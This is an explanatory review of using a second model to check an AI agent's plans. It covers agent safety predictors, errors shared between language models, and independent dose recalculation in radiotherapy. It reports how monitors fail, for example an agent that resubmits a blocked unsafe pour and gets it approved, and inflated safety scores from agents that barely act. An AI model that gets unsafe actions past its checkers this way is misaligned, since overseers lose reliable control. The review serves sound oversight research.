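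Vetoes also worked less well in a second set of tests, in which agents did simulated household jobs. Each of the four models acted and made its own predictions. The share of jobs completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three.

The veto also increased the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The average rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task on office tasks and roughly tripled on household jobs. Checking plans with the planner's own model saves the work of building a second model, but doing so before every action can use several times as many tokens as the task itself.

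### Looking further ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested whether seven models could use the beginning of a recorded task to predict if a particular later action would be risky. The models predicted up to six actions ahead for office tasks and three for household jobs. Several of them missed many more of the risky actions when they had to look beyond the next one, where prediction should be most useful.

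The models' overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate. The useful measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags. Some models with lower accuracy had steadier recall and would have made better safety checks.

The test was harder than predicting the consequences of a fixed plan, because the correct answer depended on the agent's recorded actions and a predictor had to guess what the agent would do in the meantime. A checker that received the whole plan in advance might do better when predicting equally far ahead, as the video models did when they received a robot's complete sequence of actions.

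### Scrambled warnings

To find out how agents use the predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions before the agent received them. Four of the alterations kept the verdict to block or allow an action but removed the explanation, damaged it or replaced it with text unrelated to the risk.

With Qwen, replacing genuine explanations with irrelevant ones raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. The veto still stopped the same kinds of action, but the agent no longer learned how to do the task safely. With Gemini, missing, damaged or irrelevant explanations lowered both scores, so the Gemini agent used what the predictor wrote.

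In the fifth alteration, the researchers reversed the verdict, so that the system blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most proposed actions are probably safe, so a reversed veto blocks nearly all of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A high safety score is therefore evidence of good predictions only if the agent also completes its tasks.

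One of the household jobs shows how a blocked plan can be approved on a later attempt. An agent wanted to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The predictor blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. The agent proposed pouring again, with the hazard unchanged. This time the predictor gave a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although it noted that the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

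### Sandboxes and written rules

For office tasks, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the agent's environment where actions do not affect the real one. They then applied the safety rules to the result, so any veto was based on what happened in the sandbox rather than on a prediction.

This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 with its own predictions to 82.4, and its task completion rose slightly. Qwen and a third model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored within a point of their safety scores with their own predictions, and Qwen's task completion fell by 4 points. All three agents still broke some rules. The sandbox showed the effect of one action at a time and could detect only what the available safety checks covered.

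A sandbox is a strong check when engineers can copy everything that matters. A copy of a filing system can reveal that a draft report contains private names, but not how a customer will react to an email. For a warehouse robot, the sandbox would be another simulator, which might also lack the glass door.

Some rules can be checked without prediction. *VerAct* (Nguyen) describes a system in which a language model proposes actions and a conventional program checks them against explicit constraints, such as a maximum dose of a medicine or a spending limit. In 28,080 trial runs with four language models, the system succeeded 80.1% of the time and never broke a constraint. Guardrails that relied on code written by a language model succeeded 15.4% of the time.

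Having language models verify their own actions made performance 41% worse. Confusion about time accounted for 63% of the errors and faulty arithmetic for 34%. A conventional program is good at both keeping track of time and arithmetic. It can add up the doses given in the past 24 hours, compare the total with the limit, and get the same result every time.

The perfect safety record applies only to the constraints that somebody wrote down, so the checks would still miss a harm that nobody listed, such as the blocked fire exit. Explicit checks use few resources and are dependable for known limits, so the predictor has to handle only the cases that nobody can reduce to a rule.

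### From answers to plans

The question-answering studies support using a different model as the checker, but the comparison with agents doesn't. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues counted how many wrong answers a checker accepted. Zhao and colleagues measured how safely an agent behaved after a predictor had blocked some of its actions and the agent had tried others. A predictor from another company could catch more of Qwen's errors and still lead to a lower score if its explanations were less useful to Qwen.

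The models that checked their own work were also asked different questions. In the medical study, the model judged whether its answer was correct, which meant solving almost the same problem again. When Qwen served as the predictor, it had to say what an action would lead to and which listed rule the action would break. Qwen may not have considered either when it chose the action. This task is closer to MirageCheck's neutral question, which could explain why a check by the same model still helped.

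Answers to questions are an imperfect substitute for plans. A plan succeeds or fails later, so checking it requires knowledge of what its actions will do, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem is already right or wrong and can be checked without information about the world. Plans therefore resemble factual questions more than Sudoku, so the smaller gains that Lu and colleagues found for factual questions are probably the better guide to the gains for plans.

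The evidence from answers is broader, with more than a hundred pairs of models in one study and over 120,000 judgments in the other, but most of those models were small, and much stronger ones are now available. The evidence from agents is closer to planning but covers only one agent and two alternative predictors. To choose between those predictors, an engineer would need to know how many of Qwen's unsafe actions each one flagged, but the comparison gives only overall scores.

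## Measurements of shared errors among separately built AI models

Developers who want a checker with different blind spots from the planner's often choose a model from another company. Language models have caught more wrong answers from models in other families than from models in their own, but this shows only that some of their errors differ. Several researchers have counted how many errors separately built models share, mostly by giving language models multiple-choice questions.

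### Ways to count shared errors

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 72 questions, each is the only one wrong on 8, and both are wrong on 12. On 9 of those 12, they pick the same wrong option.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same answer, right or wrong | 81% |
| Both wrong | 12% (4% if errors were independent) |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 75% |
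| Same wrong answer, when at least one is wrong | 32% |
| Share of the first model's wrong answers that the second repeats | 45% |

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. The share of the first model's errors that the second repeats matters most for a checker. If the second model solves each question itself and approves only answers that match its own, it will accept 45% of the first model's errors.

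Researchers more often report how often models give the same answer when both are wrong, which doesn't show how often both are wrong. If the two models were both wrong on only four questions and picked the same option on three, the figure would still be 75%, but the second model would accept only three of the first one's 20 mistakes, or 15%.

### The same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined cases where two models both answered a question wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. A leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

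When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one of three wrong options attracts three-quarters of all wrong answers and the other two split the rest, two models with nothing else in common will match 59% of the time when both are wrong. A checker that makes the planner's mistake can't catch it, whatever the reason they agree. But the reason affects the remedy, because an option that misleads nearly every model will probably mislead a replacement checker too.

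Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they differed in company, architecture and size. According to the regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong. This would rise to 74% if each model were one standard deviation more accurate, whereas coming from the same company added only 2 points. Goel and colleagues, using a measure called CAPA, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

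Two stronger models can give the same wrong answer less often than two weaker ones and still be worse at checking each other, because each repeats a larger share of the other's errors. For example, two weak models might each be wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.5%, so the second repeats 25% of the first one's errors. Two stronger models might each be wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 4.5%, so the second repeats 45% of the first one's errors.

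Coming from different companies also doesn't guarantee that two models err independently. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

They also had models grade other models' answers, using their own answers as the key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they counted shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models. A checker weaker than its planner would likewise reject correct answers that it couldn't find itself.

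### Three forecasters and one outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. A forecast's error was the predicted probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

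The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent ones whose average would be as reliable as the average of the correlated ones. For n equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

For the three models, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, so averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only 15%. Spiro gives 1.3, which by this formula is the most that any number of such models could reach.

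Two forecasters' errors can be correlated even when neither has made a mistake, so zero, the usual baseline for independent errors, is the wrong one here. Two perfect forecasters predicting whether a fair coin will land heads would both say 50% every time. Both would have an error of −0.5 after heads and 0.5 after tails, so their errors would have a correlation of 1. If each forecast also strayed from 50% independently, typically by 15 points, the correlation would still be 0.92.

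Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for events that nobody could have predicted. The mean squared error was 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd and averaged about 0.175 for the three models. If the crowd's error came entirely from such events, they would account for about half the variance of the models' errors, after subtracting each model's average bias, and would produce a correlation of about 0.5 by themselves. The rest of the models' errors would also have a correlation of about 0.5, which gives an effective number of about 1.5 independent models. Part of this remaining correlation may come from missing news, because the models received only each question's title and background.

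The comparison with people is also unfair. Spiro cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 paper that used different questions. A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. The same unpredictable outcomes would affect all their errors, so the correlation could be well above 0.3.

All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. Unpredictable outcomes are unlikely to explain this, because the errors they cause tend to cancel out over hundreds of questions.

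Engineers could make the same statistical mistake with world models. Two models may both correctly estimate a 1% chance that a worker will step into the robot's path. If the worker does, both predictions will look wrong, but this isn't evidence that the models share an error.

### Agreement between GPT and Claude

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement is a good sign that an answer is correct. In the main experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

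A smaller test compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 of the questions.

| Claude model | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

Ding estimated the chance rate by shuffling wrong answers between questions, which preserves each model's letter preferences, such as gpt-4.1's tendency to avoid option D whatever its content. The shuffling doesn't account for questions where one wrong answer is especially tempting.

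With only 15 joint errors, the 95% confidence interval for Haiku's 67% runs from about 42% to 85%. The result for Opus could be due to chance. The three comparisons also use the same questions and the same gpt-4.1 answers, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Still, the test suggests that a checker may approve a wrong plan because it makes the same mistake as the planner. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions, or at most 29 of the 46. It gave the same wrong answer as Haiku on ten, so at least a third of the answers they agreed on were wrong. The same is true of Sonnet.

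### Predicting shared errors from ordinary text

Developers would benefit from knowing which models share errors before testing them on thousands of questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for signs of shared errors in how models write. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much a file compressor shortened two models' responses when it processed them together. A compressor shortens text by reusing patterns, so it shortens two texts more when they share patterns. They adjusted the result for how often each character appeared, so that it mainly reflected similarities in the order of characters.

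They compared this measure with errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They preferred this rate to CAPA because CAPA also counts agreement on right answers.

Their correction for chance is easiest to follow with the pair from the first example, in which each model is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 11% of the questions that at least one got wrong. Suppose that wrong answers from other models match half the time. The expected rate of shared wrong answers is then 5.6%, and the corrected score is:

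*(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.32 − 0.056) / (1 − 0.056) ≈ 0.28*

A score of zero means the models share no more errors than expected. The correction accounts for tempting wrong options but not for differences in difficulty between questions, so hard questions can still raise the score.

The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the most different writing. The pairs with the most different writing still shared more errors than chance predicts, but the excess was about half as large. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.22. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four.

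A correlation of that size explains about 5% of the variation in rank, so the measure is a weak guide to any particular pair. The result also depends on the adjustment for character frequency, since the unadjusted measure showed a slight correlation in the opposite direction. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a multi-model system more reliable, and they leave that to future work.

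Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted almost nothing by themselves. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that checkers accept more errors when two models' solutions are alike, because they compared solutions to the problems that the models were checking, while this study compared replies to unrelated prompts.

### Causes of shared errors

Common training data is the most obvious cause of shared errors, since large language models learn from much of the same public text. Spiro found that, across five subject areas, the models' average forecasting biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. In technology, both groups overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points. Five subject areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but this pattern is what we would expect if the models had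 learned the biases from human writing.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, a subject that general text may cover unevenly. All four were wrong on 172 questions. Models that are all wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, so the evidence for shared errors comes from how often they were all wrong. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong on about half the questions, as often as random guessing, to produce 172 joint errors.

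Training one model on another's output can pass on mistakes directly, as may have happened with the DeepSeek models that began as Qwen models. It is hard to tell how common this is, because many companies don't publish how they built their models. Shared benchmarks may also contribute, because if several companies keep whichever version scores best on the same public tests, mistakes that those tests don't detect can survive in all their models. None of these studies separated the effects of data, copying and benchmarks.

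The difficulty model predicts some shared errors whenever some questions are harder than others, even if the AI models have no common history. Some answers counted as shared errors are also correct. For example, all four models in Ding's smaller test chose option D for a question whose answer key listed B, and the key may well be wrong.

*The Shared Word* (2026) describes this problem in Dutch puzzles where one word must fit three clues. Some answers marked wrong fitted all three. The researchers therefore reviewed every unexamined answer that had appeared at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored the models. Frequent answers that are marked wrong are worth checking, since several models may have found a valid answer that the key's writers missed.

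Faulty answer keys can also make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose 2% of the keys for a test with four options are wrong, and two models' real mistakes are independent. If each model is really wrong on 30% of questions, the two will give the same answer on 38% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. If each is really wrong on 5%, that figure rises to 87%, because most of their joint errors are then right answers that the key marks wrong. This could explain part of the rise in shared errors with accuracy that Kim and colleagues found. It explains much less of the sharing between weak models, whose errors are mostly real.

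### Convergence on similar representations

Large models may also make similar mistakes because they organise information in similar ways. A model converts an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models grow, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text.

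One test used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, a vision model identified the ten most similar pictures, and a language model identified the ten captions most similar to the picture's own. The score was the average share of the ten pictures whose captions were on the language model's list. Better language models had higher scores, although the highest was only about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pairs, random lists would score about 0.01.

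Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. A model that must do more tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world for models that learn which things occur together. In such a model, the similarity of two things is, apart from a constant:

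*log (how often they occur together / how often they would occur together by chance)*

If forklifts appear in 2% of all warehouse recordings but in 20% of those that show the loading bay, they are 10 times as common in the loading bay recordings as in recordings overall. Text descriptions would give the same ratio if every event produced exactly one image and one description, and no two events shared an image or a description. A closed glass door breaks this condition if it looks the same to a camera as an open doorway. Huh and colleagues accept that models with fundamentally different information can't reach the same representation.

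Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) weakened this evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by showing that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. They estimated this effect by shuffling the pictures and captions, then removed it. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares whole representations, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances.

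In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question even the agreement about neighbours. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, the overlap between the models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption with captions about the same make. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but not on fine details.

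Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of this dispute to the critics' use of tests of different strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it among 15 million items than among 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the drop. They also show that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend in whole representations, so convergence at that level remains an open question.

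Even complete convergence would not show that the models were right, because these scores measure how closely models match each other, not how accurately they represent the world. Two maps based on the same faulty survey can match perfectly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related objection that some of the apparent alignment may reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

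Huh and colleagues expect larger models to make fewer false statements, provided that their training data is diverse and complete enough. They also expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data more accurately, without exaggerating them. Converging models could therefore be right about whatever the data records well while sharing errors about whatever it omits or gets wrong. That would fit the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

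Comparing models' internal representations is also an unreliable substitute for counting the errors they share. Koepke and colleagues cite research showing that models can behave alike even when their representations differ.

### Differences that reduce shared errors

Changing both the company and the base architecture removes only part of the agreement between models' errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HuggingFace, two otherwise average models with the same company and architecture would give the same wrong answer on 54% of the questions both got wrong. For two models that differed in both respects, the figure would be 40%. Chance alone would give 13%, so changing both removes about a third of the agreement above chance.

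Models with different writing patterns also tend to share fewer errors, though nobody has shown that the differences in writing are the cause. Pairing a strong model with a weaker one may also reduce shared errors. None of these measurements directly tested the effect of different sensors or training data.

None of these studies measured world models used for physical planning, either. Huh and colleagues note that robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because costly, slow hardware limits the amount and variety of training data. Separately built robot models might therefore share fewer errors than language models do, but they might share more if their builders all rely on the same few public recordings.

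## Independent recalculation of radiotherapy plans in hospitals

Radiotherapy treats cancer with beams of radiation. Too low a dose can leave the tumour alive, and too high a dose can injure nearby organs such as the spinal cord, so hospitals need to know in advance how much radiation each part of the body will absorb. Planning software predicts this with its own dose model and searches for the beam arrangement that scores best. A second program then recalculates the dose before the first treatment. Here, the planning software's dose calculation is the planning model, and the second program is the checking model.

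Second calculations of radiotherapy plans date from the 1950s, according to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations* (Pant, Miri and colleagues, 2023). Physicists originally did them by hand, according to *Secondary Calculations*, a paper from Sun Nuclear, a company that makes a checking program.

### From the scan to the first treatment

A typical plan goes through these steps:

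1. Staff scan the patient, and software turns the scan into a map of tissue density. A doctor outlines the tumour and nearby organs and prescribes a dose, for example 66 gray in 30 sessions. One gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue.
2. The planning system uses a beam model of the hospital's treatment machine. Physicists built this model earlier by measuring the machine's beam, mostly in a tank of water, and fitting the model to the readings.
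3. The planning system tries different beam shapes and intensities, calculates the dose each would deposit, and keeps the arrangement that best treats the tumour while sparing the organs.
4. The second program recalculates the dose on the same scan, using its own beam model and often a different method.
5. A physicist compares the two results and investigates if they differ by more than a set tolerance.
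6. In many hospitals, staff also deliver the plan to a phantom, a plastic test object with radiation detectors, and compare the readings with the planning system's prediction for the phantom.

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) surveyed its members in 2012 for Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues' *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* (2021). Respondents' most common tolerance for plans with varying beam intensity was 5%. More than half compared the dose at a single point, and only 6% compared it throughout the body.

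Newer programs compare the whole dose distribution, often with a test called gamma analysis. For each point, the software searches the surrounding area in the other distribution for the best match in dose and position. With limits of 2% and 2 mm, it calculates:

*gamma = smallest value of √((distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 2%)²)*

A point passes if gamma is at most 1. If the best match is 1 mm away and differs by 1.5%, gamma is 0.90, so the point passes. The plan passes if enough of its points pass, for example 95%.

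### Plans that failed an outside audit

American hospitals that want to join certain clinical trials must first pass an audit by the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC). The auditors send a plastic head, which the hospital scans, plans for and irradiates as if it were a patient. According to *On the sensitivity of TG-119 and IROC credentialing to TPS commissioning errors*, the dose at the detectors in the target regions must be within 7% of the expected value, and the dose must fall off within 4 mm of the right place, as measured on film. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports that 82% of 1,139 irradiations passed between 2001 and 2011, and 69% would have passed with a 5% limit.

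The audit gives researchers a measured result against which to judge both kinds of check, which they rarely have. Kry and colleagues (2019), in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA*, compared 339 audit results with the hospitals' own phantom measurements and with an independent recalculation. At common tolerances, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to failing plans as the hospitals' measurements. In an earlier talk with nearly the same title, Kry reported on 337 audits, 18 of which had failed. The hospitals' measurements had flagged one of the 18 (6%), and recalculation flagged 13 (72%), although it also raised more false alarms.

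With only 18 failures, the true detection rate for recalculation could plausibly be from 47% to 90%, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be chance. The gap also doesn't depend on one choice of tolerance. Given a random failing plan and a random passing one, recalculation would rate the failing plan as worse 79% of the time, compared with 60% for measurement and 50% for guessing. Kry and colleagues found that neither method did well on smaller errors, which made an audit result poor without making it fail.

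Two features of the comparison favoured recalculation. The auditors used their own reference beam models, so an error in a hospital's beam data couldn't carry over to the check. Calculation errors were also common among the failures. *Survey results of 3D-CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* cites research that found them in 68% of failing phantoms and 17% of passing ones.

The hospitals' measurements may also be better at detecting errors than the audit suggests. A hospital whose own measurement revealed a problem with the plan would probably fix it before irradiating the audit phantom, so the errors found in the audit would mostly be ones that measurement had missed.

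*A pathway away from measurement-based patient-specific QA* (Barnes, 2025) reviews evidence against routine measurement that doesn't have this weakness. In one test, 17 hospitals measured versions of a spinal treatment plan without knowing which contained planted errors. Seven hospitals passed at least one version that would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5%, and four passed one that would have raised it by more than 10%. Barnes also cites research suggesting that measurement can detect clinically important errors if hospitals set suitable tolerances.

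### Thirty planted errors

In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation* (2023), Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues took 30 head-and-neck plans from a German hospital and made 30 faulty versions. Each fault changed at least one important dose figure by 2% or more. Eleven faults were errors involving the patient's density map, such as a setting that left part of the body out of the calculation. Eight versions used the wrong type of beam. The other 11 faults were mostly subtle errors in the beam model, of the kind that can arise when physicists measure narrow beams with an unsuitable detector.

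The researchers tested recalculation by comparing doses in the target regions and by gamma analysis. They also measured the plans on a phantom.

| Check | Faulty plans caught (sensitivity) | Sound plans passed (specificity) | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, target doses | 26 of 30 (87%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | Beam-model errors only |
| Recalculation, gamma | 14 of 30 (47%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | Beam-model errors of all types, some density errors |
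| Measurement, gamma | 23 of 30 (77%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | Mainly density errors, some beam-model errors |

Recalculation with target doses caught all 11 density errors and all eight wrong beams, but only seven of the 11 beam-model errors. The four it missed affected the output of narrow beams or the sharpness of beam edges. Measurement missed some errors of the same kind, so some might get past both checks.

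Some density errors were visible because the two programs, which shared a scan and a set of outlines, handled the same instruction differently. In the faulty plans, users had mistakenly chosen the planning system's option to assign a density to everything outside an outline. The checking program always applied the density to the inside, so its result differed sharply.

Measurement in a phantom can't reveal a density error in the patient's scan, because the phantom replaces the patient. But measurement missed only seven faulty plans, so it must have flagged at least four of the 11 with density errors. Those plans probably failed for other reasons, since measurement also flagged nine of the 30 sound plans. Counting every flagged faulty plan as a detected error can therefore overstate what a check detects.

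The researchers had chosen their tolerances using the same 60 plans, which tends to make results look better than they are. They then tested the tolerances on seven new sound plans and seven new faulty ones. Of the faulty plans, recalculation caught six using target doses and two using gamma analysis, while measurement caught four. The three methods ranked in the same order as before, though seven faulty plans is a very small sample.

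As with any veto, false alarms would be a problem when faulty plans are rare. If one plan in 100 were faulty, only about 3% of the warnings from the target-dose check would be for faulty plans. A hospital would need either a looser tolerance, which would miss more errors, or a more accurate checking program.

### Accuracy and workload

In *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient-specific quality assurance*, Hoffmann, Linaa and Møller (2025) measured how strict a hospital can practically be when checking plans. They recalculated the plans of 100 patients with three checkers. One used a faster, approximate method. The other two used Monte Carlo simulation, which follows large numbers of simulated particles through the body, and differed only in their beam models. One had a generic model based on pooled data from many machines, and the other had a custom model based on measurements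 at the hospital.

| Checking program | Limit on target dose that flags fewer than 10% of plans | Plans that pass a strict double test |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate method | 4.5% | 13% |
| Monte Carlo, generic beam model | 1.5% | 70% |
| Monte Carlo, custom beam model | 1% | 80% |

The double test required the average target dose to agree within 1.5% and at least 95% of points to pass gamma analysis at 2% and 2 mm. A more accurate checker let the hospital use a tighter limit for the same amount of work. But the study used ordinary plans without planted errors, so it measured how strict the check was, not how many errors it caught.

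An inaccurate checker can also lead staff to weaken the check. Pant and colleagues tested their hospital's checker, a simple commercial program, on 13 plans. Its doses differed from the planning system's by more than 5% at about 60% of the points tested, and at 97% of those in lung plans, because it handled the boundaries between lung and denser tissue poorly. Staff had previously dealt with this by having the planning system recalculate the dose as if the patient's body were water. The two programs then agreed better, but the check no longer covered the calculation used for treatment.

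A crude checker can be better than an accurate one if its weaknesses differ from the planner's. In the lung plans, though, the crude checker's weaknesses produced so many warnings that the warnings were nearly useless. With Pant and colleagues' own Monte Carlo checker, the share of points beyond 5% fell to 22%, and each plan took 9 to 18 minutes to calculate on a large computer cluster.

### Shared scans and shared beam data

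The second program usually receives the scan, the outlines and the beam settings from the planning system. If a doctor has outlined the wrong area as tumour, both programs will correctly calculate the dose to that area. This is the error of specification from the warehouse example, and a better dose calculation doesn't fix it. If the patient has lost weight since the scan, both programs will calculate the dose using the patient's earlier body shape.

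The same problem can arise in brachytherapy, a treatment in which a machine moves a small radioactive source through tubes placed in or near the tumour. Suppose a staff member marks the end of a tube 1 cm from its true position. If the second program receives the marked position from the planning system, it will confirm the dose, and the source will stop 1 cm from where it should.

Beam data are a less obvious shared input. According to Pant and colleagues, AAPM Task Group 219 and the earlier Task Group 114 require an independent check to use algorithms or software different from the planning system's. A checking program can meet that requirement and still rely on the same beam measurements as the planning system. Sun Nuclear reports that some checking programs even used tables of beam data taken from the planning system, though the company has an interest in criticising older products.

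Suppose a narrow beam delivers 70% of the dose of a standard beam, but a physicist's detector is too wide and reads 65%. To deliver 2 gray, the planning system will run the beam for 2 / 0.65, or about 3.08 units, and the patient will receive 3.08 × 0.70, or about 2.15 gray, which is nearly 8% too much. A checking program that uses the same 65% reading will calculate 2 gray and miss the error, even if a different company wrote it and it uses a different algorithm.

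Testing the planning system against its own beam data wouldn't reveal the error either. One test in *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 5.b* compares the dose the system calculates in water with some of the measurements used to build its beam model. This can expose a poor fit or a software fault, but a system that reproduced the wrong reading would pass.

Wegener and colleagues say the checking program's data should ideally come from separate measurements, but hospitals may not do this in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues' custom model used largely the same measurements as the planning system, plus some extra readings for small beams. Pant and colleagues set the overall dose scale of their Monte Carlo checker by matching it to the planning system's dose for a standard beam. If the planning system had overestimated that dose by 3%, the checker would have had the same error.

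The custom beam model agreed with the planning system more often than the generic model did, partly because it described the hospital's machine better. For example, the generic model for one type of beam gave too low a dose in all five lung plans that used it. But the custom model would also agree more often if the checking program and the planning system both contained an error from the same measurements, so agreement on ordinary plans can't show whether a checker is better or just less independent.

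Data from other hospitals avoid this problem but may not fit the local machine. *Comprehensive Patient-Specific Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Quality Assurance Comparing Mobius3D/FX to Conventional Methods* describes a commercial checker whose beam models come from IROC's records of hundreds of machines. During installation, physicists compare these models with the planning system's data and can adjust the models. If they adjust them only to match the planning system, they lose some of the independence that made recalculation so effective in the audits.

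A hospital could keep more of that independence by having another physicist remeasure the most uncertain beams with a different detector. The hospital would need to do this only when setting up the program, and the new data would help check every later plan.

### Calculation against measurement

Unlike recalculation, measurement tests the machine as well as the prediction. If one of the metal leaves that shape the beam stops 2 mm short of its intended position, both programs will still calculate the dose for the intended position. Detectors in a phantom may register the difference if the fault is large enough and occurs during the test. Wegener and colleagues left machine faults out of their experiment because recalculation can't find them, so their figures understate the value of measurement.

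| Fault | Recalculation | Measurement on a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong density in the patient's scan | Can catch it if the program builds its own density map | Cannot catch it |
| Error in the planning system's beam model | Can catch it if the beam data are separate | Can catch it if it is large enough |
| Plan altered on its way to the machine | Cannot catch it if the program received the original | Can catch it |
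| Leaf or other machine part out of position | Cannot catch it | Can catch it if it occurs during the test |
| Wrong area outlined as tumour | Cannot catch it | Cannot catch it |

Barnes cites a study that found at least one data transfer failure in 19.7% of 2,774 plans. Most of the failures occurred in steps done by hand. To catch such errors without a phantom, physicists can compare the plan with the machine's log file, which records the leaf positions and other settings during delivery.

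Sun, Rangaraj and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation*, compared recalculation followed by log-file analysis with conventional measurement, using 16 plans for cancers of the head and neck, rectum, breast and prostate. They started from the common view that no single method detects every possible error, and argued that conventional measurements may be too insensitive to detect many errors in calculation, transfer and delivery. Recalculation with log-file analysis covers more of the process than recalculation alone, but 16 plans are too few to show how often the combination would miss a rare fault.

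Log files have a weakness similar to that of a check that uses the planner's own model. The recorded positions come from the machine's own sensors, so if a sensor is wrong, the log can show a leaf in the right place when it isn't. Barnes therefore recommends using log files to check that the right plan reached the machine, and separate tests to check the machine itself.

Barnes argues that hospitals with those tests in place don't necessarily need to measure every plan. Machine faults affect many patients, so regular tests of the machine can find them more efficiently than a new measurement for each patient. In one British survey that Barnes cites, 23% of respondents said they had never changed a plan because of a measurement. This could mean that their plans were good or that their measurements missed the bad ones.

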